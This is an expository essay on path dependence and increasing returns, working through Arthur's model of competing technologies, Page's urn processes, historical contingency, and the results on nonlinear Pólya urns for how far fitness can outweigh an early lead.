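# Path dependence and increasing returns: when small early events make outcomes unpredictable

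## How a small early event can decide a final outcome

Path dependence means that the long-run outcome of a process depends on events during the process, not only on its starting conditions. Railway track is a standard example. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, although engineers have usually favoured a broader width. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, traces this width to George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the first modern railways in the 1820s. Later companies wanted to exchange traffic with their neighbours, so they nearly always built to the same width.

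In many markets, an observer who knows which options are competing, what every chooser wants and how the choosers decide can predict the winner. This may be impossible when whichever option happens to be ahead gains an advantage from being ahead.

Economists speak of increasing returns when each adoption of an option raises what the next adopter gains by choosing it. One cause is learning, since engineers improve a machine as experience with it accumulates. Another is a network effect, where a product becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it or a compatible one, as with railway gauges. Both are forms of positive feedback, in which being ahead helps a competitor get further ahead. Under diminishing returns, each adoption instead lowers what the next adopter gains. In *Increasing Returns*, the economist W. Brian Arthur gives the example of Norwegian hydropower, which shares the market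 with oil because power costs more once producers have used up the limited number of good sites.

By 1890, Alfred Marshall had seen that if several firms compete and each one's costs fall as it grows, one of them should end up with the whole market. But he could say only that it would be whichever firm first got a good start. To get past this, Arthur followed the contest adopter by adopter, including small chance events. He described the approach in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the preface to *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994), he recalls that the paper spent six years with editors and referees before the *Economic Journal* published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

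### Two sides of a road

The working paper opens with the example of an island where cars all arrive at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and start with no preference. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it. At first, drivers' choices are fairly random. Then one side happens to get far enough ahead, and soon all the other drivers choose it too.

Nobody could have predicted which side of the road the island's drivers would settle on. A dog running into the road or the timing of a traffic light might have decided it. Once they have settled, offering individual drivers a small payment to switch sides would achieve nothing, because anyone who switched would be driving into oncoming traffic. This situation, in which every new chooser picks the leading option and ordinary inducements no longer change the result, is called lock-in.

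An observer who knew about every dog and every traffic light could presumably have predicted the result. Arthur accepts this, and defines "historical small events" as whatever lies outside the observer's knowledge. His claim therefore requires only that there is a limit to how much detail anyone can observe, not that the world is fundamentally random.

### Arthur's model

The road example is too loose to calculate with, so Arthur built a stricter one. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete machine. Each adopter keeps the old machine until it wears out, then must immediately choose A or B and keep it permanently. Half the adopters are R-adopters, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-adopters, who naturally prefer B.

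Let n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> be the numbers of adopters who have already chosen A and B. An R-adopter receives a<sub>R</sub> + r·n<sub>A</sub> from choosing A and b<sub>R</sub> + r·n<sub>B</sub> from choosing B. An S-adopter receives a<sub>S</sub> + s·n<sub>A</sub> from A and b<sub>S</sub> + s·n<sub>B</sub> from B. R-adopters naturally prefer A, so a<sub>R</sub> is larger than b<sub>R</sub>. S-adopters naturally prefer B, so b<sub>S</sub> is larger than a<sub>S</sub>. Returns increase when r and s are positive, stay constant when they are zero, and diminish when they are negative.

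The observer knows all of these numbers. The only unknown is the order in which the old machines wear out, so to the observer the next adopter is as likely to be an R as an S.

Only the difference in adoptions, d = n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub>, matters for what happens next. While d is close to zero, each type follows its natural preference. An R-adopter raises d by one and an S-adopter lowers it by one, so d follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on a fair coin. Under increasing returns, if A gets more than (b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>)/s ahead, its larger following outweighs the S-adopters' preference for B. Both types then choose A, and its lead can only grow. If B gets more than (a<sub>R</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>)/r ahead, the R-adopters switch to B in the same way. These two values of d are barriers at which the random walk stops, and it reaches one or the other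 with probability one.

In this model, the outcome is unpredictable because adopters prefer different options and arrive in an unknown order. Increasing returns alone would not make it unpredictable. If every adopter were of the same type, the first would choose the option that was better at the start, the second would have even more reason to choose it, and anyone could predict the result.

With constant returns there are no barriers, because nobody ever switches. Chance still changes d, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After 100 adoptions the typical difference is 10, which puts A's market share about 5 percentage points away from one half. After 10,000 the typical difference is 100, and the share is off by half a point. With diminishing returns, adopters of both types choose the technology that has fallen behind once the gap is wide enough,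 so the difference stays within fixed limits and the shares again approach fifty-fifty. In both cases the observer can forecast the final shares without knowing the order of arrival.

### A worked example

Suppose R-adopters initially prefer A by 2 units, S-adopters initially prefer B by 1, and each past adoption adds 0.1 to the payoff of the option adopted. The starting payoffs can be set at any level because only the differences between them affect the choice.

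| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | 10 + 0.1 × past adoptions of A | 8 + 0.1 × past adoptions of B |
| S-adopter | 9 + 0.1 × past adoptions of A | 10 + 0.1 × past adoptions of B |

R-adopters switch to B once it leads by 20, and S-adopters switch to A once it leads by 10. Adopters are indifferent at exactly those leads, but the arithmetic below counts them as choosing the leader. The walk starts at zero, 20 steps above the barrier where B wins and 10 steps below the barrier where A wins.

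In a fair walk, A's chance of winning from any position is the average of its chances one step up and one step down, so it rises in a straight line from 0 at B's barrier to 1 at A's. A level start is 20 steps from B's barrier and 10 from A's, which gives A a chance of 20/(20 + 10), or 2/3. Lecture notes from a Harvard mathematics course give the expected length of such a walk as the product of the distances to the two barriers, here 20 × 10 = 200 adoptions.

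A is the favourite because its opponents are easier to win over. The general formula for its chance from a level start is

s(a<sub>R</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>) / [s(a<sub>R</sub> − b<sub>R</sub>) + r(b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>)].

The 1983 working paper gives a different expression, with r(a<sub>S</sub> − b<sub>S</sub>) in the numerator. That cannot be right, because a<sub>S</sub> is smaller than b<sub>S</sub>, and the numbers above would give A a probability of −1. Correcting the signs gives 1/3, which is B's probability. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also gives B's probability as A's in its formula for equal numbers of the two types.

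At the start, then, the observer can be confident that one technology will eventually take every later adopter, but will name the wrong one a third of the time. The forecast improves as a lead grows. When A is 5 ahead, its chance of winning is 25/30, about 83 per cent, though on average it takes another 125 adoptions to settle the outcome. When A is 9 ahead, its chance is 29/30. When B is 10 ahead, A's chance is 1/3.

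Until lock-in, each arrival changes A's chance of winning by 1/30, whether it comes early or late. Arrivals after lock-in don't change it at all. No single adopter therefore decides a contest that starts level, and an early adopter has no more influence than a later one who arrives before lock-in. Early arrivals matter more on average because the contest is certain to still be open when they come.

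To predict the winner, an observer needs to know the mix of adopters more than the strength of increasing returns. If each adoption adds only 0.01 instead of 0.1, the barriers move out to 200 and 100 and the average contest lasts 20,000 adoptions instead of 200, but A's chance of winning is still exactly 2/3. Increasing returns that are weaker for everybody therefore delay the result without changing the odds. Changing the mix of adopters does change them. If 55 per cent of arrivals are R-adopters, the formula for a biased walk puts A's chance at 98 per cent in the original example; if 55 per cent are S-adopters, it is 13 per cent. A modest but persistent imbalance can thus make the winner fairly easy to predict, even with increasing returns.

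### Four properties

Arthur draws four conclusions about choice under increasing returns.

Even an observer who knows all the preferences and payoffs cannot predict the final market shares. In the example, the best estimate of A's eventual share is 2/3, but this is certain to be badly wrong because the share will end up close to either one or zero.

The process is also non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if different sequences of small events almost always lead to the same long-run result, as they do under constant and diminishing returns. Under increasing returns, two markets with identical adopters can end up with different technologies because the adopters arrived in a different order. This affects explanations of the past as well as forecasts. Arthur warns that a winning technology may have become superior as a result of winning. His example is the petrol car, which in his account gained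 its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He cites engineering studies from the 1970s suggesting that a properly developed steam car might have done as well or better. He advises caution about such claims, and paper studies are weak evidence about a technology that never had the same development.

Inflexibility is the third property. Once a market has locked in, small taxes or subsidies have no effect, and the subsidy needed to change adopters' choices keeps growing. When A leads by 20 in the worked example, S-adopters are 1 unit better off with A, so a subsidy of slightly more than 1 unit would bring them back to B. When A leads by 110, it takes more than 10 units. If a government wants to keep both technologies in use, too small a subsidy does nothing, and a large one may drive out the leader instead. Arthur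 advises a government that clearly favours one technology to promote it at the outset.

Finally, the outcome may be inefficient even though every adopter chooses sensibly. Arthur's 1989 article gives an example, which Puffert reproduces, in which all adopters are alike. Technology A pays 10 to its first adopter and 0.1 more with each adoption. Technology B pays only 4 at first but gains 0.3 each time. The first adopter takes A, and so does everyone afterwards. Had they all taken B, its payoff would have caught up with A's after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would have been 31, compared with 19 for A after as many adoptions. Chance plays no part in this example, and an observer can predict the poor result perfectly. Inefficiency and unpredictability are therefore separate properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Scott Page judges in *Competing Technologies, Increasing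 Returns, and Lock-In* that Arthur's contribution was to make the claim that markets choose the best technology conditional.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody in the model owns A or B. An owner could cut the price early on, or pay people to adopt, and recover the money later. This is a central objection of the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. As Puffert explains their argument, the owner of B in the example just given could sell below cost until B's payoff had overtaken A's. But the owner would have to know in advance that B would improve faster, and with a new technology often nobody knows that.

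Adopters in the model also ignore the future, since the benefit they get depends only on how many people have already chosen. This assumption fits a machine whose design is fixed at purchase much better than it fits a product with network effects, such as a telephone, whose buyer cares about who will have one next year. If adopters do look ahead, a belief about which option will win can be self-fulfilling even when there is very little evidence for it. According to the abstract of Arthur's 1989 article, rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse.

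The model also assumes that adopters cannot wait, because their old machines have worn out and they must have new ones. Real buyers can often hold off until a winner emerges, and Arthur left the effect of waiting as an open question. He also left out any outside force that might end a lock-in. Wilfred Dolfsma and Loet Leydesdorff extended the model to include such forces. They argue that escaping a lock-in requires another force of selection besides the market and the technology itself (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009).

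The model also assumes that the gains from adoption never level off. Arthur notes that if they do, the two technologies may share the market. In the worked example, if payoffs stopped rising after nine adoptions, A's earlier adoptions could add at most 0.9 units to its payoff, which is too little to win over an S-adopter, who prefers B by 1 unit. No one would switch, and the shares would move towards fifty-fifty, as they do under constant returns.

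## Which kinds of path dependence defeat prediction

The claim that "history matters" is nearly always true and of little use to a forecaster. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gives the example of the westward expansion of the United States. Which regions gained settlers in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the three years before. But people might well have moved from Ohio to California eventually, with or without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. If so, someone in 1848 could have predicted that settlers would fill the West, but not which parts they would fill first.

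### What depends on the past

Page distinguishes two kinds of path dependence. Outcome dependence means that what happens in one period depends on earlier outcomes or on the date. Equilibrium dependence means that earlier outcomes also affect the long-run distribution, which is how often each outcome occurs once the process has settled. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse, and only equilibrium dependence can make long-run forecasts unreliable.

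He illustrates this with urns of maroon and brown balls. In each period someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds more balls according to a fixed rule. A draw could stand for a country's choice between a market solution and a bureaucratic one.

In the Balancing Process, the urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, and each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. If the first draw is maroon, the next is brown with probability 2/3, so outcomes depend on the past. But the shares always return towards half and half, because if the urn becomes 60 per cent maroon, for example, maroon draws become more common and each adds a brown ball.

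The Pólya process starts with the same two balls, but each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. The shares again settle, but they can settle at any value. The chance of drawing three maroon balls and then a brown one is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. The chance of drawing the brown ball first is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Three maroon draws in four can come in four orders, each with the same chance, so their total chance is 4/20, or 1/5. Zero, one, two and four maroon draws each have a chance of 1/5 as well. The same pattern holds for any number of draws, so at the start every final share is equally likely.

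Both of those sequences leave four maroon balls and two brown ones in the urn, so a forecaster who knows the contents learns nothing more from the order of the draws. Page calls this "phat" dependence (an anagram of "path") and keeps the term "path-dependent" for processes in which order can matter. Order matters if the first draw adds one ball of the drawn colour, the second adds two and the third adds four. Two maroon draws followed by a brown one then leave four maroon balls and five brown, while a brown draw followed by two maroon ones leaves seven maroon and two brown.

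A forecaster has to record more of the past when the order of events matters, but a forecast can be impossible even when it doesn't. The final share of maroon in the Pólya process is unpredictable at the start, even though the order of draws is irrelevant. Early draws still have more influence than late ones. The first draw moves the expected final share from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point.

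Other authors use the words differently. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), the economic historian Paul David calls a process path-dependent if its long-run distribution develops as a consequence of its own history. The Pólya process meets that definition. John Jackson and Ken Kollman likewise equate path dependence with equilibrium dependence in *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence*. They contrast it with processes in which only recent history matters and with processes in which history doesn't matter at all.

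A process that depends only on recent history can still be predictable in the long run. In Page's Forgetting Process, each draw from an urn adds a ball of the same colour, which leaves the urn after a fixed number of periods. A colour that gets ahead early is more likely to be drawn for a while, but its lead doesn't last. This process meets the conditions of the Ergodic Theorem: it has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them never change, and every state can be reached from every other, even if the route is unlikely. Any process that meets these conditions has only one long-run distribution.

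Anyone who claims that an early event changed the long run must therefore explain which condition fails. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the last condition fails because no sequence of arrivals can bring B back once A has locked in. Page warns that even when all the conditions hold, a process with very many states may take so long to reach its long-run distribution that the prediction means little.

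Sensitivity to initial conditions, in the sense used in chaos theory, is different because it occurs in systems with no randomness. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, discards anything before the decimal point, and repeats. Two sequences that start a billionth apart are about a thousandth apart after 20 steps, but after 30, knowing one no longer helps to predict the other. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by about ten steps. With the Pólya urn, the forecaster already knows the starting contents exactly, but this doesn't help because the uncertainty comes from future draws.

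### Increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient

Page also argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium dependence. For urns, he defines increasing returns by probability instead of payoff, so returns are increasing if drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

To show that increasing returns aren't necessary, he uses an urn with one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball, and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown work the same way. Every draw makes the drawn colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But counting red and maroon as one colour, and green and brown as another, gives a Pólya process. The combined share of red and maroon can settle at any value between 0 and 1, because drawing either colour adds a ball of the other. Institutions that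 make one another more useful could have the same effect.

His Biased Pólya Process shows that increasing returns aren't sufficient to make the long-run outcome depend on early events. The urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, so a maroon first draw raises the chance of maroon from 1/3 to 2/5. Drawing brown in period t adds 2t brown balls, so a brown first draw raises the chance of brown from 2/3 to 4/5. Both colours have increasing returns, but brown's are so much stronger that its share approaches 100 per cent whatever the early draws are.

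Page thinks the early car market worked like this. Electric cars initially outsold petrol cars, but drivers could carry petrol in a can, most Americans lived in the countryside, and the limited electricity supply stopped at the cities. He expects petrol would win almost every time if history were rerun. This is a judgement, and he doesn't estimate how strong the feedbacks were. His argument is also more convincing about electric cars than about steam cars, which also burned liquid fuel and which Arthur considered petrol's serious rival.

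Page argues that increasing returns can produce different outcomes only if one choice discourages or excludes another. He imagines five people and two kinds of typewriter, each priced at 5. Person 1 values either kind at 2, person 2 at 4, and so on up to person 5 at 10. Each sale of one kind raises everyone's value for that kind by 2 but doesn't change their value for the other. If people can buy both, all five eventually own both, whichever kind sells first.

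Now suppose each sale lowers everyone's value for the other kind by 2 and leaves their value for the kind sold unchanged. If persons 5, 4 and 3 all begin by buying the first kind, the second never sells. If person 5 begins with the first kind and person 4 with the second, person 3 buys neither, and the market ends up with one machine of the first kind and two of the second.

Page concludes that harm to rivals is the true cause of path dependence here and that increasing returns only exaggerate it. This conclusion depends partly on what he counts as harm. He acknowledges that positive feedback would be enough to cause path dependence if each person could buy only one typewriter, but he counts that limit as a harm to the other option. Arthur's adopters face the same limit. A forecaster needs to know whether both options can survive side by side, because if they can, increasing returns may help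 both without producing a single winner.

### Waste and unpredictability

A separate dispute concerns whether path dependence leads to bad results. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divide it into three degrees:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
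- In second-degree path dependence, the chosen path turns out to be worse than another, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- In third-degree path dependence, people end up on a worse path although a feasible way of recognising and reaching a better one exists or existed.

They illustrate the degrees with three imaginary versions of the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was first-degree. If Betamax later proved better in ways that early buyers couldn't foresee, it was second-degree. If most buyers already preferred Betamax but didn't know that the others did too, so that a slim lead for VHS grew into dominance, it was third-degree.

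Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third degree conflicts with the standard economic model, in which rational behaviour leads to "efficient, and therefore predictable, outcomes". But efficiency predicts the winner only when one option is better than the rest, and they accept that it cannot pick out one of several equally efficient options. A race between two equally good options that start level is therefore the hardest kind to predict, with a chance of 1/2 for each, though neither result is wasteful. In Arthur's example of identical adopters, by contrast, the waste is certain from the start.

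If one option is only slightly better than the others, knowing which one may not help a forecaster much, but little harm is done if a worse option wins. A large difference in quality makes the wrong outcome more harmful, but the better option will often be more likely to win. The most uncertain contests may therefore be among those where a win for a worse option does the least harm.

Predictions also depend on what the participants know. In Arthur's example, 100 adopters would receive a total of 1,885 units from B and 1,495 from A. B will predictably win if it has an owner who knows this and can afford to subsidise early adopters, but A will predictably win if everyone considers only the next payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that third-degree cases require very restrictive conditions, because somebody must know enough to choose correctly and yet fail to profit from that knowledge.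 This is a reason to expect avoidable waste to be rare where options have owners, but it doesn't help predict which of two equally good options will win.

David rejects the idea that path dependence implies either unpredictability or inefficiency. He adds that judging its economic cost requires comparing whole paths, including some that never happened, rather than only their final states.

### Contingency where there is no urn

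In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposes a definition of contingency that can be applied to wars and conquests, which have no known rule like the one for adding balls to an urn. On her definition, an event is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. This is broader than chaos, because it also applies where chance plays a part, and a historian can treat any earlier moment as the start.

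Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, explains the idea by comparing several possible histories that are almost identical at some date. If they then diverge, the actual outcome was contingent, and if they converge, it was close to inevitable. Contingency in this sense has little to do with whether the world is deterministic. Slightly different starting points can lead to very different outcomes in a deterministic world, and different routes can lead to the same outcome in a random one. In the Balancing Process, for example, the draws are random but the final outcome is fixed.

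Bouterse applies this to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914. Saying there was an attempt on his life leaves open whether he survived. The First World War was contingent if it would not have happened had he lived, even if every detail of that day had a sufficient cause. If the war would have happened anyway, it was inevitable in a stronger sense. The alternatives must also have been possible at the time. Caesar could have stayed on his side of the Rubicon in 49 BC, but he could not have worn a watch, even though no law of physics forbids it.

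How fixed an outcome is can depend on the starting date. Bouterse notes that someone who thinks science is contingent should regard its content in 2065 as much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because many alternatives had disappeared in between. Outcomes can also be stable in the long run even when many accidents happen along the way. Farr (2021), in *Review of Causation in Science, by Yemima Ben-Menahem*, gives Ben-Menahem's example of eyes and wings, which evolution predictably produces through contingent processes.

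Castaldi and Dosi, in *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, describe the same contrast as a landscape in which height stands for competitive success. If the landscape has a single peak, competitors who keep climbing reach the same summit from anywhere, but if it has many, the summit they reach depends on where they start and how they move. But an observer of society usually sees only one of the histories that the starting conditions allowed. Ben-Menahem nevertheless argues, in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016), that evidence can confirm or disconfirm claims about what would have happened, though she adds that such claims are sensitive to how the historian describes the event.

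### When a forecaster can name the result

A long-run result may be predictable from the start, only after an early phase, or only in broader terms. Two more of Page's urns help show the difference. In the Cascade, people draw from an urn with one ball of each colour, without adding any, until the same colour comes up three times in a row, and then remove the other ball permanently. In the Burden of History Process, the first draw determines about half of all the balls ever added, the second about a quarter, the third about an eighth, and so on.

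| Urn | Forecast at the start | Forecast after an early phase |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Process | Half maroon, half brown | No change |
| Biased Pólya Process | Almost entirely brown | No change |
| Cascade | One colour will take over, each with a chance of 1/2 | The latest colour has a chance of 4/7 after one draw, 5/7 after two in a row and 1 after three |
| Burden of History Process | The shares will settle, but could do so almost anywhere | After three draws, only about an eighth of the final mix remains open |
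| Pólya process | The shares will settle, with every final share equally likely | After 70 maroon draws in 100, maroon's final share has a 95 per cent chance of being between about 60 and 78 per cent |

The Cascade takes seven draws on average to settle. A forecaster who waits for the third matching draw always predicts the outcome correctly, but by then it is too late to influence it.

Path dependence requires only that events can lead to different endings, so a path-dependent contest can still be predictable at the start if one ending is much more likely than the others. In Arthur's model, either technology can lock in, but if a small majority of adopters naturally prefer A, A can be almost certain to win.

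Broader forecasts can succeed where specific ones fail, because more sequences of events lead to a broadly described outcome. A forecaster may be confident that one video format will win without knowing which. Bakaiev (2019) makes the same point about the First World War in *The (Im)possible Ways of History*. Nationalism, imperialism and the conflict in the Balkans made a war between the European powers likely at some point early in the twentieth century, but did much less to make it likely to begin on 28 July 1914.

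Almost any result will look inevitable if it is described vaguely enough afterwards. A fair test of predictability therefore uses a description chosen before the outcome is known, with as much detail as the decision requires. To decide whether to rent out video tapes, a shop may need to know only that some format will last, but to decide which tapes to buy, it needs to know which format will last.

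## How large an advantage must be to overcome an early lead

In Page's Biased Pólya Process, brown has such strong feedback that it wins whatever the early draws are. In the plain Pólya process, neither colour has an advantage, and the early draws strongly affect the outcome. Many contests lie between these extremes, with one competitor somewhat better and the other somewhat ahead. A forecaster needs a model that separates the effect of being better from the effect of being ahead to judge which will matter more.

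Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, analyse an urn that does this. Competitor i holds X<sub>i</sub> units, which may be balls, customers or anything else it can accumulate. It also has a fitness f<sub>i</sub>, which stands for its intrinsic advantage, the part of its strength that doesn't come from already being ahead. Units arrive one at a time, and competitor i gets the next one with probability

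f<sub>i</sub>X<sub>i</sub><sup>β</sup> / (f<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub><sup>β</sup> + f<sub>2</sub>X<sub>2</sub><sup>β</sup>).

The exponent β is the feedback strength. Suppose the leader has 2 units and a fitness of 1, while its rival has 1 unit and a fitness of 1.5. With β = 0, the lead has no effect, and the leader has a 40 per cent chance of getting the next unit. That chance rises to 57 per cent with β = 1 and 73 per cent with β = 2.

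### When the better competitor is sure to win

Jiang and colleagues find that when β ≤ 1, the fitter competitor always takes a permanent lead eventually, however far behind it starts. When β > 1, the less fit competitor has some chance of taking every unit after a certain point.

| Feedback strength | Equal fitness | Unequal fitness |
|---|---|---|
| β from 0 to 1/2 | The lead changes hands for ever, while the shares approach one half | The fitter competitor eventually leads for good, and the shares settle at fixed values |
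| β between 1/2 and 1 | One competitor eventually leads for good, but the shares still approach one half | The fitter competitor eventually leads for good, and the shares settle at fixed values |
| β = 1 | The shares can settle anywhere | The fitter competitor's share approaches 100 per cent |
| β above 1 | One competitor gets every unit after some point, and it can be either | One competitor gets every unit after some point, and it can be either |

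The proof uses a construction by Rubin that gives each of the two competitors its own independent clock. A competitor with j units gains its next one when its clock rings, after a random wait that averages 1/(f·j<sup>β</sup>). If the waits follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a competitor's clock rings first equals its chance of gaining the next unit under the urn's rule.

With β = 1 and a fitness of 1, a competitor that starts with one unit takes an average of 7.5 units of time to reach 1,000 units and 14.4 to reach a million. The average time grows without limit as the target rises. A competitor that is 10 per cent fitter takes an eleventh less time, which saves 0.7 on the way to 1,000 and 1.3 on the way to a million. Starting with two units instead of one saves an average of 1 unit of time, whatever the target. A fitness advantage therefore saves more time than any head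 start if the contest goes on long enough.

With β = 2, the waits between units shrink so quickly that a competitor starting with one unit collects infinitely many in a finite time, which averages 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. The first competitor to do so takes all the later units, because the other has only a finite number at that moment. A 10 per cent advantage in fitness now shortens this average time by only 0.15. The first wait alone averages 1 and accounts for 92 per cent of the variance of the total, so if both competitors start with one unit, the winner is very often the one that happens to get its second unit first.

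### "Eventually" can be very late

A guarantee that the better competitor eventually wins may have little practical value. *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulation of the case β = 1 in which both competitors start with one unit and one is 10 per cent fitter. The less fit competitor gets ahead early, and the fitter one overtakes it only after 69,426 steps. With the same random numbers but an advantage of 20 or 50 per cent, the fitter competitor wins quickly. This single run was chosen to illustrate the effect, but the paper's theorems show that such delays are a regular feature of the model.

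One measure of a contest's length is the time of its last tie. If the fitter competitor has a 10 per cent advantage and starts with one unit, the chance of another tie after t steps falls no faster than t<sup>−0.1</sup> in the long run, so halving that chance takes at least 1,024 times as many steps. If it starts with 10 units, the exponent is between −0.91 and −1, and halving the chance takes only roughly twice as many steps.

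In a smooth approximation without chance, each competitor grows at the rate dX/dt = fX<sup>β</sup>. The stronger the feedback, the more the early leader grows before a fitter rival catches up. Suppose the leader starts with twice as many units and the rival is 10 per cent fitter. The leader grows to 6 times its starting size before the rival catches up if β = 0, 15 times if β = 0.5, and 1,024 times if β = 1. In the last case, a firm that starts with 200 customers against 100 would have 204,800 by the time it lost the lead. Few markets grow that much before a new product makes both competitors obsolete.

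Below β = 1, the fitter competitor may win by very little. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, show that each competitor's final share is proportional to f<sup>1/(1−β)</sup>, where f is its fitness, whatever the head start. A 10 per cent advantage in fitness leads to a share of 52 per cent at β = 0, 55 per cent at β = 0.5 and 72 per cent at β = 0.9. In this range, stronger feedback gives the fitter competitor a larger final share, but that share takes longer to reach.

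A contest can last a long time without being close. If r is the ratio of the fitter competitor's fitness to the other's, the chance of at least n ties is at most (2/(r + 1))<sup>n−1</sup> for any feedback strength. Adding up these limits shows that a contest with a 10 per cent advantage has at most 21 ties on average, including the one at the start. In a typical long contest, the less fit competitor gets lucky early, stays ahead for a very long time, and then falls behind permanently.

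When β is above 1, the fitter competitor can lose, but mostly early on. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, nearly all the contests won by the less fit competitor ended early, while some of those won by the fitter one lasted a very long time. If the two are still level after a long time, the fitter one is therefore a strong favourite.

A losing competitor can also keep growing for a long time. Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024) show in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* that when β is above 1, the chance that the loser ends up with more than x units falls only as x<sup>1−β</sup>. At β = 1.5, a loser is half as likely to pass 40,000 units as to pass 10,000. Forecasters therefore can't conclude that a smaller competitor still has a good chance of winning just because it is still gaining customers.

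### The exchange rate between head start and fitness

The smooth approximation also shows how much fitness it takes to cancel a head start when β is above 1. Solving dX/dt = fX<sup>β</sup> from a starting size x gives

X<sup>1−β</sup> = x<sup>1−β</sup> − (β − 1)ft.

Because 1 − β is negative, X becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero. This happens at the time

t = 1 / [(β − 1)·f·x<sup>β−1</sup>].

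The competitor with the larger value of f·x<sup>β−1</sup> gets there first and wins. This derivation leaves out chance, but Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that, as the starting numbers become very large, the full random process follows the same rule.

It follows that a head start by a factor of h cancels a fitness ratio of h<sup>β−1</sup>.

| Feedback strength β | Fitness ratio that cancels a twofold head start | Fitness ratio that cancels a tenfold head start |
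|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 |

A competitor that is 10 per cent fitter can overcome a twofold head start only if β is below about 1.14. A better latecomer can therefore still win when feedback is slightly stronger than linear.

Neither competitor is the favourite at the balance point, where f·x<sup>β−1</sup> is the same for both. With β = 2 and one competitor twice as fit, this point is reached when the fitter one has a third of the units. The shares move towards a balance point and stay there if β is below 1. When β is above 1, they move away from it, so it becomes what *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) calls a boundary between two monopolies.

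If each competitor's pull grows exponentially with its size rather than as a power of its size, fitness hardly matters. When pull is f·e<sup>X</sup>, doubling a competitor's fitness has the same effect as giving it ln 2, or about 0.7, of a unit more at the start, however many units the competitors already have. Gottfried and Grosskinsky give an example in which three equally fit competitors start with 6, 4 and 4 units. The leader has a 65 to 71 per cent chance of winning all the units that follow.

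These results are hard to apply because β is hard to measure. Gottfried and Grosskinsky acknowledge that feedback functions in applications are usually hypothetical. An observer who knows only that β is between 1.1 and 2 can't tell whether a rival needs to be 26 per cent fitter or ten times as fit to overcome a tenfold head start. Experiments that rerun the same market can help estimate β, but most historical contests happened only once.

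### How much advantage it takes to outweigh luck

The exchange rate shows which is the favourite, but the favourite may be only slightly more likely to win. The clocks can be used to calculate how much more likely. The figures below are derived from the model, not measured in any market.

When β = 2 and both competitors start with x units, a competitor with fitness f takes an average time of about 1/(fx) to collect infinitely many units, with a variance of about 1/(3f²x³). If one competitor has fitness 1 and the other 1 + δ, where δ is small, the fitter one finishes earlier by about δ/x on average. The standard deviation of the gap between their finishing times is about √(2/(3x³)), so the average gap is about δ√(1.5x) standard deviations.

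For large x the gap roughly follows a normal distribution, so odds of 95 per cent require 1.64 standard deviations. The necessary advantage is then

δ ≈ 1.64 / √(1.5x).

An advantage of about 13 per cent is enough to overcome an early lead when each competitor starts with 100 units, and about 1.3 per cent is enough when each starts with 10,000. With a hundred times as many starting units, an advantage one-tenth the size is enough.

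The formula assumes δ is small. Without that approximation, the advantage needed is slightly larger, at 14 per cent for 100 units and 1.35 per cent for 10,000.

A theorem about head starts provides an independent check on the 14 per cent figure above. Oliveira (2008), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, shows that between equally fit competitors, the lead needed for given odds of winning grows with the square root of the starting number. For β = 2, in the version that Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote, a leader who starts with N + d units against N − d has a 95 per cent chance of winning when d is 1.64 × √(N/6). (Oliveira's introduction uses the combined total in place of N, which makes the lead about 1.4 times too large.) With N = 100, the leader needs 106.7 units against 93.3, a ratio of 1.14. This agrees with the earlier figure, because at β = 2 a head start and a fitness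 advantage of the same ratio have the same effect.

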